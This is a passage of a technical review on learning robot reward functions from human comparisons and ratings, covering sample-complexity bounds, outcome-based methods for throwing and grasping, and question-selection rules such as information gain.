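A robot has to score new throws, so an accurate fitted reward matters more than the exact order of the old throws. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) measure the error as the squared difference between the estimated and true values of one throw's lead over the other, averaged over the pairs that the person compared. For a linear reward with d weights and m comparisons, the best achievable error is proportional to d/m. This rate holds under both the Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's model.

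We can work out the constant for close calls under Bradley–Terry. Each answer's statistical information about a lead is p(1 − p), which is ¼ when p is ½. If all m comparisons were about the same lead, the variance of its estimate would be about 4/m. With d weights to estimate, the information is divided among them, so the average variance is about 4d/m.

An error of 0.2 in a lead can turn a true 50% into a predicted 55%. Keeping the typical error to 0.2 takes about 100 comparisons per dimension. Miss distance and speed together would therefore need 200 comparisons, about the most that Akrour and colleagues wanted to ask of an expert. A linear reward on all 1,100 numbers in the recorded trajectory would need 110,000.

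In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) analyse a system that also has to learn how its actions affect the world. They prove that a number of answers proportional to d²/ε² is enough to find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best. This is an upper bound, so fewer may be enough. The number of answers does not depend on how many states or actions there are, but the number of trajectories does. A small outcome space therefore reduces the number of answers needed, but not necessarily the number of trajectories.

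The method collects all its pairs of trajectories before the person answers any questions, picking pairs whose features differ in directions that earlier pairs did not cover. Learning an approximate linear reward therefore requires choosing the pairs carefully, but not adapting each question to the previous answers, as learning an exact ranking does.

### When only a few features matter

A designer may have a long list of features and suspect that only a few matter, without knowing which. Yao and colleagues show that if only k of the d weights differ from zero, the best achievable error falls from d/m to

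k log(d/k) / m.

The logarithm arises because the learner has to find out which features matter. There are about 600,000 ways to choose 2 features from 1,100, so identifying the right pair takes about 19 bits of information.

If the person cares about 2 of 1,100 features, k log(d/k) is about 13. Ignoring constants, the learner then needs about 13/1,100 as many comparisons as a method that doesn't assume sparsity. A learner given the right two features from the start does even better, since its error is proportional to 2/m. By this measure, most of the saving comes from having few relevant features, and a smaller part comes from knowing which ones they are. However, the relevant features must be on the list. How far a throw missed is not one of the 1,100 numbers in the log, and a method that only selects from the log can't construct it.

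The estimator that achieves this rate has to try every possible subset of features. A computer could do this for 2 features out of 1,100, but there are about 7 × 10²³ ways to choose 10. The practical alternative is ℓ₁ regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so pushes most of them to zero. Its error is at most proportional to k log(d)/m if the compared pairs vary the features independently enough. Without that condition, Yao and colleagues can only guarantee an error at most proportional to the square root of this quantity, so halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons instead of twice as many. They report that such methods also outperform widely used baselines on preference data for language models.

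### Why a flexible reward costs more per dimension

A linear reward has one unknown weight per dimension, whereas a Gaussian process needs answers from every region of the outcome space. If it needs ten points along each dimension to follow the function's shape, it needs 100 points in two dimensions and a million in six. A smoother function needs fewer points, but the total still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

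Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, give the rates. Their learner looks for an option that is nearly as good as the best one, in the sense that the person would choose the best over it with a probability of at most ½ + ε. For a linear reward, a number of comparisons proportional to d/ε² is sufficient. For the Matérn family, a common group of Gaussian process models with a parameter ν for smoothness, the number grows as

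(1/ε)^(2 + d/ν).

The dimension is now in the exponent. The table shows how many comparisons the bounds require when ε is 0.1, as a multiple of the number required for one dimension. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Linear reward | Matérn, ν = 2.5 (smoother) | Matérn, ν = 1.5 (rougher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.3 | 22 |
| 6 | 6 | 100 | 2,200 |

This supports the view of Pinsler and colleagues that learning a reward directly on motion parameters takes too many answers. For a linear reward, learning on a throw's six motion parameters instead of its two outcomes takes three times as many answers. If the reward is equally smooth in both spaces, it takes 40 times as many for the smoother Matérn model and more than 460 times as many for the rougher one.

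The squared exponential kernel, which Chu and Ghahramani used, only partly avoids this problem. Kayal and colleagues give its requirement as 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, but those factors depend on the dimension. The usual bound on how much can be learned about such a function from m observations grows as (log m)^(d+1). When m is 1,000, log m is about 7, so each added dimension can still multiply the bound by about 7. The kernel also assumes an extremely smooth reward, so it poorly describes a person who accepts any throw that stays a metre away from a bystander and rejects all others.

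The number of questions would grow with the dimension in the same way if people gave numerical scores instead of comparisons. The rates that Kayal and colleagues prove for comparisons are of the same order as the best possible rates for numerical scores. They call the match with the Matérn lower bound an informal justification, because that bound assumes a different kind of noise. Still, the result weakens the objection of Daniel and colleagues that a comparison conveys only one bit. Asking for comparisons may change the number of questions by a constant factor, which can matter a lot in practice.

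Neural networks also need more comparisons as the number of inputs grows. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* that the squared error of the fitted reward falls at least as fast as m^(−β/(d+2β)), apart from logarithmic factors, where m is the number of comparisons, d is the number of inputs and β measures the smoothness of the true reward. With β = 2, halving this bound takes 8 times as many comparisons for two inputs and 32 times as many for six. Halving the corresponding bound for a linear reward takes twice as many, regardless of the number of inputs.

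Luo and colleagues also find that the learner can make better decisions with the same reward error if the best option is usually a clear winner. With two inputs and β = 2, halving the bound on the loss from wrong decisions takes 512 times as many comparisons if nothing is known about how clear the preferences are, but only 8 times as many in the limiting case of perfectly clear preferences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives a related bound on the share of pairs that a fitted model orders correctly, which is also stronger when one option leads by a large margin in more of the pairs.

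This is consistent with Drago and colleagues' advice to ask about close calls, because that advice is for recovering the whole reward function. Luo and colleagues only need to find the best option, and even an inaccurate reward model will pick it when it leads by a wide margin.

The experiments used a simulated teacher, ten inputs and 16,384 training comparisons, far more than one person would answer. Decisions became worse as the share of answers replaced with nearly random ones increased from 10% to 80%.

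Learning takes even more comparisons when the reward depends on every state and action. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, study a learner that executes two trajectories per round and receives one comparison of them. Their algorithm is guaranteed to approach the best policy for any Matérn kernel, but slowly. With ν = 2.5 and states and actions that together have two dimensions, halving the bound on the average loss takes about 33 times as many rounds. The throwing arm's log has 11 numbers per time step, and with 11 dimensions the factor is about 25 billion. These are upper bounds, and a better algorithm or analysis may lower them, but they show how much harder it is to guarantee good performance without a short list of outcomes.

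### What the bounds take for granted

Each of these results assumes that the learner already has the right description of the options. Jamieson and Nowak assume known item positions, while Yao et al. and Zhan et al. assume a known feature map. Kayal et al. and Pavlovic et al. assume a known kernel, which specifies which inputs matter and how smooth the reward is. The networks of Luo et al. don't require a kernel, but their inputs must determine the reward.

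The bounds don't include the work of obtaining this description, which can be far greater than the work of answering the comparisons. Canal and colleagues derived the positions of their 10,000 foods from 958,479 crowdsourced similarity judgements. Each simulated search for a person's ideal point then took 80 questions. This makes sense if many people can use the same map, but it wouldn't be worthwhile for a single user. In robotics, a designer can often write the outcome map by hand.

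The results also assume that a person's answers agree with some reward on the known outcomes, apart from random errors. Most results specify the form of these errors, usually Bradley–Terry, and treat them as independent across answers. Under these assumptions, enough well-chosen comparisons bring the estimate as close to the true reward as needed. If the person also judges by something outside the outcome map, more comparisons can't remove the resulting error.

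## Robot methods that learn the reward on outcomes

Even with an outcome map, a robot can't ask useful questions at first. An untrained arm throws the ball almost anywhere, and a person's opinion of 20 wild throws gives little information about which of two accurate throws she would prefer. Because the robot needs the reward model and the throws to improve each other, Daniel and colleagues (2014) trained the policy and the reward model together. Pinsler and colleagues (2018) extended the idea.

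### Ratings, and a rule for when to ask for one

In each round of Daniel and colleagues' method, the robot draws a batch of motion parameters from its current policy, executes the motions and records the outcomes. A Gaussian process then predicts a reward for each outcome. Because the person gives numerical ratings, whose errors the model assumes are normally distributed, Gaussian process regression can compute the posterior over rewards exactly, without the Laplace approximation that comparisons require.

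A policy search algorithm uses the predicted rewards to shift the policy toward motion parameters with high predicted rewards. Daniel and colleagues used relative entropy policy search, which limits how far each new policy can move from the previous one. This limit suits a learned reward because the model's predictions are only reliable near outcomes that someone has rated.

Before the policy changes, the system decides whether to ask for a rating. It nominates the outcome that looks most worth rating, using a criterion from Bayesian optimisation, and asks about it only if

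σ(o) / √β > λ.

Here σ(o) is the standard deviation of the model's prediction at outcome o, β is the estimated variance of the person's rating errors, and λ is a threshold that the designer sets. If the ratings are typically off by 20 points and λ is 1.5, the robot asks for a rating only when σ(o) is more than 30 points. One rating brings σ(o) at that outcome below 20 points, so if λ is at least 1, the robot doesn't ask about that outcome again or about very similar ones.

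When the system requests a rating, the robot repeats the movement in front of the person. The system then updates the reward model and selects another candidate outcome. It stops requesting ratings for that round when the candidate already has a rating or fails the test.

The robot chooses which outcome to have rated only from those it has already produced. A rating of some other outcome might be more informative, but the robot doesn't know which movement would lead to it, or whether any movement could. In *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) considered also learning a model that predicts outcomes from movements, but expected that the robot would have to execute far more trajectories to learn it. Their journal version also estimates from the ratings how much each outcome matters, so an unnecessary outcome on the designer's list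 does less harm.

### Reaching with five joints

In the main simulated test, an arm with five joints had to bring its hand to a target. Twenty parameters shaped the movement of each joint, so the policy had to set 100 in total. The true reward was 1,000 minus 100 for every unit of distance between the hand and the target.

Daniel and colleagues deliberately made the outcomes harder to learn from by giving the reward model the five joint angles, although the hand's position in the plane would have been enough. The model therefore had to learn from the ratings how the angles determine the distance to the target. Raising λ from 1.3 to 1.5 cut the number of ratings by about half but lowered the reward moderately, and at λ = 2 the results began to deteriorate.

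To check whether the outcomes helped, they also tried Bayesian optimisation directly on the 100 motion parameters. It had not found a good solution after 50 ratings, and by then the method with outcomes was significantly better (p < 0.05).

But the outcomes may not explain the whole gap. Bayesian optimisation needs a rating for every movement it executes, so with 50 ratings it could learn from only 50 movements. Policy search can execute hundreds of movements while the person rates a few dozen. Policy search also improves the current policy step by step, whereas Bayesian optimisation looks for the best setting anywhere in a 100-dimensional space. The experiment shows that combining outcomes with policy search makes much better use of ratings, but not how much each contributes.

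Daniel and colleagues compared ratings with slightly imperfect demonstrations on an easier task, in which a movement with 20 motion parameters had to pass through one or two given points. With one point, the robot did better from ratings than from the same number of demonstrations, scoring 999 against 984 after 20 of each. With two points, demonstrations were better after five interactions, at 994 against 971, but ratings were ahead after 20, at 999 against 996.

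### Grasping by fingertip forces

In the test on a physical robot, a five-fingered hand had to pick up a small cardboard box containing 350 grams of metal. The hand had no camera and no information about the object. The policy set the hand's 15 joints, and the outcomes were the strengths of the fingertip forces, which the system calculated from the joint torques. A person rated grasps on a scale from −1,000 to 1,000.

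The robot learned a successful grasp in all three trials of 150 attempts each. It asked for 6 ratings in the first trial, 12 in the second and 27 in the third.

The third trial needed more ratings because the end joint of the thumb failed partway through. The robot could no longer reproduce the grasp that had earned good ratings, so it tried others. These grasps produced forces unlike any that the person had rated, so the uncertainty rose above the threshold and the robot started asking for ratings again. A fixed schedule of questions might have ended before the joint failed.

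A grasp counted as fully successful only if it held the box firmly and kept it in its original orientation. Daniel and colleagues included only forces in the outcomes, not orientation. For comparison, they wrote a simple reward by hand for reaching a certain total force. The robot learned to lift the box with either reward, but it kept the box's orientation only with the learned one.

The outcome assumption was therefore false, strictly speaking, because the person cared about something that φ didn't record. The method still worked, presumably because tilted boxes tended to produce a different pattern of forces across the fingers, which the model could associate with lower ratings.

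A reward model based on forces doesn't depend on the object's shape or on the joint angles that produce the forces, so the robot could reuse it for a different object. In a further trial, Daniel and colleagues replaced the box with a wooden pestle and gave the robot the six ratings from the first trial. The robot learned to grasp the pestle reliably without new ratings, although its fingers had to take different positions to produce similar forces. A reward model based on joint angles would have been much less useful, because the good angles had changed. This was a single trial, and the pestle was roughly similar in size to the box.

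### A second reward model for the motion parameters

The 2014 method reduces the number of answers people have to give, but its reward model can score a throw only after the ball has landed. Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee had already built a system that used a reward model on motion parameters to learn from comparisons how a robot should hand over an object. Pinsler and colleagues combined the two approaches by using one reward model for outcomes and another for motion parameters.

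Their algorithm works as follows for the ball-throwing task.

1. The system receives the target's position and chooses an option, which here means the end of the landscape from which to throw. Each option has its own policy.
2. It draws six motion parameters from that policy, and the arm makes the throw.
3. The outcome map reduces the trajectory to the miss distance and the release speed.
4. The system calculates how much the outcome reward model would be expected to change if the person compared this throw with the previous one. If the expected change exceeds λ, it asks her.
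5. Her answer, if there is one, updates the outcome reward model. The model's predicted reward for the throw then becomes a training target for the second reward model, whose inputs are the target's position and the six motion parameters.
6. The system updates the option's policy with the help of these rewards.

The question in step 4 has two possible answers, so the rule weights the effect of each by its predicted probability:

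P(B ≻ A) · D_B + P(A ≻ B) · D_A > λ.

D_B is the change in the model if the person says B is better, and D_A is the change if she says A is. Both are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the system considered repeating the question about throws A and B from the earlier example, it would weight D_B by 0.64 and D_A by 0.36. λ means something different here than in the 2014 rule, so the values of 1.3 there and 0.3 here are not comparable.

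### Why two models save both answers and throws

Suppose the arm hits the target once from the left end and once from the right, at the same release speed. The joint settings may be completely different, but the outcomes are identical, so a reward model on outcomes can apply what it learns from the person's answers about one throw to the other. A reward model on motion parameters would have to learn about the two throws separately and would therefore need more answers from the person.

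The second model reduces the number of throws needed by predicting, before the arm moves, how well throws from each end are likely to score for the current target and how uncertain those predictions are. The system adds a bonus for uncertainty to each predicted score and chooses the end with the higher total, so it occasionally tries the end with the less certain prediction. Without these predictions, it would have to try both ends repeatedly for many different targets to find out which is better.

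The second model has seven inputs, so it needs many training examples. The outcome reward model supplies them by scoring every throw, including those the person never compared. Pinsler and colleagues store each throw's outcome alongside its motion parameters, so a later answer from the person can correct the scores of earlier throws.

The second model copies the outcome model's mistakes. If the outcome model overestimates the reward for fast throws, every fast throw adds another training example with too high a reward. With more throws, the second model predicts the wrong value with more certainty, and only further answers from people can correct it.

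*User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2025) divides the work similarly, but at a different point. It predicts each outcome from the settings with its own Gaussian process, then scores the outcomes with another Gaussian process fitted to comparisons, rather than predicting the reward from the settings in one step. This requires a separate model for each outcome, but those models describe only what the settings do, so they remain valid if the person changes her mind or somebody else takes over.

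### Ball throwing and grasping in simulation

In the ball-throwing experiment, each of four runs started with 25 random throws and continued for 500. By then, the system chose the better end 97% of the time. A version that had no outcome reward model and fitted the motion-parameter models directly to the comparisons chose the better end 75% of the time, earned less reward, and varied more between runs. Pinsler and colleagues attribute these worse results to the larger number of inputs and the uncertainty about what outcome a given setting will produce. They report how many throws each version made but not how many answers it received, so the figures don't show how many answers the outcome model saved.

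Another experiment tested several values of the threshold λ over 200 throws. The system asked about 60 questions at λ = 0.3 and about 10 at λ = 0.9. At every threshold tested, it chose the better end more than 90% of the time after the first 50 throws. At λ = 0.9, though, the average reward levelled off at 1.85, compared with about 2.05 at lower thresholds. Pinsler and colleagues suspect that the system settled early on a biased reward model that was good enough for choosing an end but not for fine-tuning a throw.

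Pinsler (2017), in *Data-Efficient Learning of Robotic Grasps From Human Preferences*, the master's thesis behind the paper, compared the learned reward with the true one after 100 throws. They were similar except in scale and curvature. The difference in scale doesn't affect which throw is best, but the difference in curvature can matter because the policy maximises the average reward over many throws, and curvature determines how much an occasional bad throw lowers that average.

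The grasping experiment used a simulated robot hand with three options: a pinch grasp, a power grasp and a medium wrap. Ten motion parameters set the hand's orientation and its position before and during the grasp. The three outcomes were how far the object moved horizontally, how far it moved vertically and how much it turned. The designers first set the motion parameters manually for 12 demonstrations of each type of grasp. Over the next 250 attempts, the success rate, averaged over three runs, rose from 58% to 89%.

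The system started with a good rule for choosing the type of grasp, which matched the object's shape to places where earlier grasps had succeeded. The untrained reward models interfered with this rule at first. According to Pinsler, the share of correct choices fell to 70% during training before recovering to 94%. The overall improvement therefore came from better execution of each type of grasp.

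The experiment did not test the system without the outcome reward model, so it shows that the complete system can learn to grasp, but not how much the outcomes contributed to the improvement. It also used only a few objects. When Pinsler tested the method on a larger set, the success rate started at about 50%, fell to 25% after 50 attempts and reached only 53% after 500. He suggested improving either the reward model or the way the system finds places to grasp, so it is unclear whether the outcomes caused the poor result.

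### What a simulated teacher can't test

In the ball-throwing task, the simulated teacher's formula used only the miss distance and the release speed, and the learner received exactly these two numbers as outcomes, so the outcome assumption was true by design. The difference between 97% and 75% shows how much a robot can gain from knowing the right outcomes if the teacher judges by them, but it provides no evidence that people judge by them.

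The teacher's errors also had the form that the reward model assumed. The program added an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, as in Thurstone's model. If two throws have the same speed and their misses differ by one unit, such a teacher prefers the worse throw about 24% of the time. This error rate is quite high, but the errors average out over many answers, while a person's may not. If she always overrates throws from her side of the landscape, for example, the average of her answers will be wrong however many she gives.

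The grasping teacher was a slightly harder test because its reward also depended on the number of contact points between the hand and the object, which the outcomes left out. Suppose two grasps move and turn the object in the same way, but one has 12 contacts and the other has 6, both when the fingers close and after the lift. The formula gives the grasp with 12 contacts a lead of 0.69, so this teacher would choose it about 69% of the time. The outcome reward model can't represent this preference and treats it as noise. Even so, the success rate reached 89%. One possible reason is that objects with few contacts are more likely to slip or turn, so the outcomes would indirectly capture some of the missing information.

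A simulated teacher also uses every term of its formula in every comparison. Merker and colleagues note that the usual Bradley–Terry approach does not explicitly model attention. If someone looks only at where the ball lands in one comparison and only at its speed in the next, a program that always uses both will not simulate her judgments well.

A simulated teacher can provide data on accuracy, but only people can report what it is like to teach the robot. A program doesn't get bored, and it can answer a question about two almost identical throws as easily as any other. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) criticises earlier methods for concentrating on the final performance or accuracy of the learned preferences and paying less attention to the user's experience of teaching the robot.

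Simulated teachers remain useful for comparing algorithms because a researcher can repeat an experiment many times, give every method the same teacher and calculate exactly how far each result is from the true reward. In the reaching experiment of Daniel and colleagues, learning was similar with a human rater and a simulated one, which suggests that the simulated errors were realistic enough for that task. But the researchers chose the goal of the task, so the rater's own idea of a good movement played little part.

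### Mini-golf with ten people

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) tested a related method on people in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*. The method fits a Gaussian process to comparisons, using a short list of trajectory features, which play the same role as outcomes. The statistical model is essentially that of Chu and Ghahramani, except that the designer picks an arbitrary point in the feature space and fixes its reward at zero, because comparisons leave the zero point open. The system chooses each question for its information gain. Bıyık and colleagues assume a short list of features to keep the computation manageable, and consider this a very mild restriction compared with the usual assumption that the reward is linear.

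In their study, a mobile robot with an arm hit a golf ball toward eight targets. Ten people aged 19 to 28 each began by giving each target a different score from 2 to 9. The robot wasn't given the scores or the targets' locations. It could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which were the two features.

Each person answered 50 comparisons in a shuffled order. The new method and a linear reward model each trained on 15 comparisons that they had selected, and a Gaussian process trained on 15 selected at random. The remaining 5 served as a test. The robot then performed the shot that each of the three models rated best, and the person rated each shot from 1 to 9.

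| Method | Share of test answers predicted | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

The ± values are standard errors, and the new method's advantage was statistically significant for both measures (p < 0.05). Fifteen comparisons were therefore enough for a robot to learn something useful about a person's preferences in two dimensions. The accuracy figures are rough because they come from only 50 answers, five per person.

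The task was almost impossible for the linear model, because a linear reward is always highest at an extreme, such as the fastest possible shot or the one furthest to the left. Its best shot could therefore never be one at a target in the middle. Bıyık and colleagues point out that a linear model could have represented the scores if its features had included the distance to each target. The linear model's poor result shows that speed and angle are the wrong features for a linear reward, and that a Gaussian process is less sensitive to the choice of features. The comparison between chosen and random questions is fairer, because both versions used the same kind of reward model.

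The study used real people, but it provides limited evidence for the outcome assumption. The motion parameters, speed and angle, largely determine where the ball goes. The experiment had no separate outcome space, so it couldn't test whether learning on outcomes is better than learning on motion parameters. People also scored the targets before making any comparisons, which told them what to judge by. The model failed to predict 26% of the test answers, and the study doesn't show how much of this was due to people's mistakes, the small amount of training data or a preference for something other than the target, such as a smooth swing.

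The journal version, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023), adds a simulated test with more features. In two tasks, one with two features and one with four, the Gaussian process could match a linear model even when the true reward was linear. In the third task, a simulated swimmer with ten features, it was still behind the linear model after 200 answers, though it was improving. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this gap to the number of features, which fits the theoretical result that flexible reward models need many more answers as the dimension grows.

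The ten features in the swimming task were the recorded angles, speeds and torques, averaged over time. Hand-designed features would probably have made the task easier. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that their method makes features easier to design but doesn't remove the need to design them, because the full trajectory has far too many dimensions to be used directly.

Researchers can also give people a reward function indirectly, through task instructions. *CRED* (2026) did this in a study with physical robots. In a navigation task, the researchers told participants that the robot could cross grass but that such routes might use more energy. They chose these instructions to match a linear reward with fixed weights on path length and the distance covered on each of four surfaces. They then measured how closely the learned reward correlated with this linear reward. Such a study has a known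 correct answer, as a simulation does, but also includes real human errors and misunderstandings. However, the study can't show which features participants would have used on their own, because they were trying to judge by the features the researchers had selected.

When a robot adapts to someone's personal taste, there is no formula to compare the learned reward with. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) uses a Gaussian process with the Laplace approximation to learn an individual wearer's preferences for a motorised exoskeleton. The wearer compares pairs of the device's actions and classifies single actions as unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable. The system turns these labels into additional comparisons, since acceptable actions rank above ambiguous ones, which rank above unacceptable ones. If the wearer has labelled three actions unacceptable,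 three ambiguous and four acceptable, the labels order 33 pairs without any further trials.

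## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

After 100 throws, a robot could ask a person about any of 4,950 pairs, and picking pairs at random loses much of the benefit of a small outcome space. To pick well, the robot needs an acquisition function, a formula that scores every possible question so the robot can ask the highest-scoring one. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) cites volume removal, from 2017, as an earlier rule and information gain, from 2019, as the state of the art.

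### Volume removal

Each answer takes belief away from the candidate reward models that made it improbable. If b(w) is the belief in the weights w, the volume that answer q to question Q removes is

1 − Σ b(w) P(q | Q, w).

This is the belief removed in the first step of Bayes' rule, before the rescaling. The remaining belief sums to the predicted probability of the answer, so a surprising answer removes more than an expected one. Since the learner can't choose the answer, a cautious version of the selection rule asks the question whose likelier answer removes the most belief. That amount is at most one half, which the learner reaches when it predicts 50:50.

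If the person never makes a mistake, each question chosen by this rule halves the set of remaining candidates, which is ideal. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the rule can give its top score to a useless question. Suppose the robot shows her throw A and an exact copy of throw A. Every candidate gives each answer a probability of one half, so either answer removes half of the volume and the question gets the top score. But the answer halves the weight of every candidate, so after rescaling the belief is exactly what it was before.

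### Information gain

Information gain separates the learner's uncertainty from the person's:

I(Q) = H(q | Q) − E[H(q | Q, w)].

H is entropy. For a choice between two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at 50:50 and zero when the answer is certain. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what she will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, even if the learner knew her weights, because she sometimes errs. The difference is how much the learner can expect to learn about the weights from her answer.

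The two equally likely candidates from the earlier example illustrate this. The accuracy-minded one has weights of −2 on miss and −0.25 on speed, and the speed-minded one has weights of −1 and −0.5. The last three columns are in bits.

| Throw B compared with throw A | Chance of "B", accuracy-minded | Chance of "B", speed-minded | Uncertainty about the answer | Her own inconsistency | Information gain |
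|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m closer, 0.2 m/s faster | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 m closer, 2 m/s faster | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 3 m closer, 12 m/s faster | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 3 m closer, same speed | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Volume removal gives the first three questions the same score because the learner is equally unsure of the answer to each. But in the first, the person can barely tell the throws apart, so her answer is nearly a coin toss whichever kind of person she is. The second is the original question. The third multiplies both differences by six, and one answer to it moves the belief to 95%, as far as six matching answers to the original question would. In the last question, the throws are easy to tell apart, but both candidates predict the same choice.

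A good question is therefore one that the learner can't predict but the person can answer easily. This also qualifies the advice of Drago and colleagues to ask about close calls. A close call between two very different throws says a lot about how she trades accuracy against speed, while a close call between two similar throws says almost nothing. (The λ rule of Pinsler and colleagues is a relative of information gain, since it asks only when the expected change in the reward model is large enough.)

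The 0.72-bit figure is correct only if the Bradley–Terry model remains accurate for such large differences. A person who answers carelessly 10% of the time will do so no matter how far apart the throws are.

### The calculation needs samples from the belief

A real learner has more than two candidates to consider. It draws M sets of weights from its current belief and approximates the information gain as

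I(Q) ≈ (1/M) Σ Σ P(q | Q, w) log₂ [M · P(q | Q, w) / Σ P(q | Q, w′)],

where the outer sums run over the possible answers and the sampled weights, and the sum in the denominator runs over the samples again. With the two candidates as the only samples, this gives 0.04 bits for the original question, as before.

The samples have to represent the belief well. This is manageable for a linear reward on two outcomes, where the samples are points in a plane, but much harder for a neural network with thousands of parameters. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, say this is why the earlier work on information gain used only low-dimensional reward models. Searching for the best question also takes longer as the number of dimensions grows. In *Improving through Interaction*, the search for a set of four trajectories to rank took 0.4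 seconds with four features per trajectory and 6.3 seconds with 32.

### Tracking a belief over neural networks

Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, makes the calculation feasible for a neural network by letting the network's parameters vary in only 200 directions. Their standard network has two hidden layers of 64 units, and the connections between those layers alone have 4,096 parameters. A normal distribution over those parameters would need a covariance matrix with almost 17 million entries, compared with 40,000 for 200 directions.

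To find the directions, the method first trains the network on eight answered comparisons and saves 200 snapshots of its parameters along the way. A standard matrix technique, singular value decomposition, then extracts the main directions in which the parameters moved. Any network that the method considers has the parameters

θ = Az + θ*,

where θ* is the last snapshot, the columns of A are the directions, and z is a list of 200 numbers. The belief is a normal distribution over z.

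For each question, the method draws 100 values of z, turns them into 100 networks and uses these to calculate the information gain of the available pairs. After the answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the belief. Engineers use such filters to track a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Here the unknown quantity is z and the measurement is the answer y, which is 1 or 0. The filter shifts the mean of the belief by

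K(y − ŷ),

where ŷ is the predicted probability that y is 1. The gain K sets how far each of the 200 numbers moves. To calculate it, the filter approximates the Bradley–Terry formula by a straight line around the current mean, and the line is steepest when the prediction is near 50:50. The update needs only the latest answer, whereas the rival methods in Zhou and Biyik's tests retrained on all the answers so far.

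These tests used 12 tasks from a benchmark of recorded behaviour, including simulated running, maze navigation and a robot hand twirling a pen. After the eight warm-up comparisons, each method could select 60 pairs of 50-step segments for a simulated teacher to compare. Between 5% and 15% of the teacher's answers were wrong. PreferenceEKF predicted new answers significantly better over the course of learning than three of its four rivals (p < 0.001). The fourth, which samples the parameters of the network's last layer, did about as well (p = 0.064) but took 780 minutes, compared with 12 for PreferenceEKF.

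Choosing the questions contributed little to this result. PreferenceEKF did not perform significantly better with questions chosen by information gain than with random questions (p = 0.077). A conventional ensemble, which trains five separate networks and treats them as samples from the belief, gained about 12 times as much from choosing its questions but still performed worse than PreferenceEKF. PreferenceEKF's advantage therefore comes mainly from how it fits and updates the reward model.

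Zhou and Biyik also tried choosing questions by the entropy of the predicted answer alone, which leaves out the second term of the information gain. This was the least effective of their three rules overall, as one would expect if some answers are uncertain only because the options are nearly equal.

When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, the policies performed similarly whichever method had learned the reward, so better predictions did not lead to better behaviour either.

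The results were weaker on crowd-sourced human comparisons. Neither PreferenceEKF nor the other methods predicted the answers well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik think this is probably because the crowd had several different preferences, which a single normal distribution can't represent. But the test doesn't rule out that people made more mistakes than the simulated teacher, or judged by something the recorded states don't contain.

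### Fewer parameters are not fewer outcomes

An outcome map, such as the one that reduces a throw to two outcomes, limits what the reward can depend on, however many parameters the reward model has. The 200 directions in PreferenceEKF also reduce dimension, but by limiting which reward functions the learner considers. PreferenceEKF's network still takes in every recorded quantity in every state, so two trajectories with the same result can receive different scores.

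The method therefore doesn't assume that a person judges by a few things, and it gives no evidence that she does. Its directions also don't have to correspond to anything she might care about. When Zhou and Biyik replaced them with enough random directions, the method did as well or better. A designer could not expect random measurements of a throw to work as well as miss distance and speed.

Sixty answers also can't determine 200 numbers, because each answer narrows the filter's belief along at most one direction. At least 140 independent directions are therefore as uncertain at the end as at the start. The learner can still make good predictions about trajectories whose scores hardly depend on those directions, but it has not learned how the person would judge trajectories for which they matter.

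### Questions that show the robot improving

People don't always want to answer the most informative questions. Suppose a robot has nearly learned that someone considers missing by a metre as bad as throwing 10 metres per second faster. It now learns most from asking her to compare pairs such as a fast, accurate throw and a gentle throw that misses by a lot. It would hardly ever show her the gentle, accurate throw she wants, because she would obviously prefer it, so the robot seems to her to be making no progress.

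*Improving through Interaction* explains this geometrically for a linear reward. The two terms of the information gain favour options that score equally under the current estimate of her weights but lie far apart in the outcome space. If the possible outcomes fill a ball, options with equal scores lie on a flat slice through it, and the widest slice passes through the centre, where the reward is zero. The best outcome is at the edge of the ball, where the slice shrinks to a single point, so the options on it can't differ.

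The paper's alternative, CMA-ES-IG, builds on CMA-ES, an optimisation method that needs only rankings. CMA-ES keeps a normal distribution over the outcome space, draws a few candidates from it, and moves the distribution toward those the person ranks highest. Its candidates improve over time but are often hard to tell apart. CMA-ES-IG instead draws many candidates, groups them into one cluster for each option in the question, and shows the person the centre of each cluster, so the options are both promising and distinct. It relies on the spread between clusters to make the answers informative and, despite its name, doesn't calculate information gain.

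In simulations, 100 users with linear rewards each ranked four trajectories 30 times. The table shows the average agreement between the estimated and true weights over the session, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Dimensions | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
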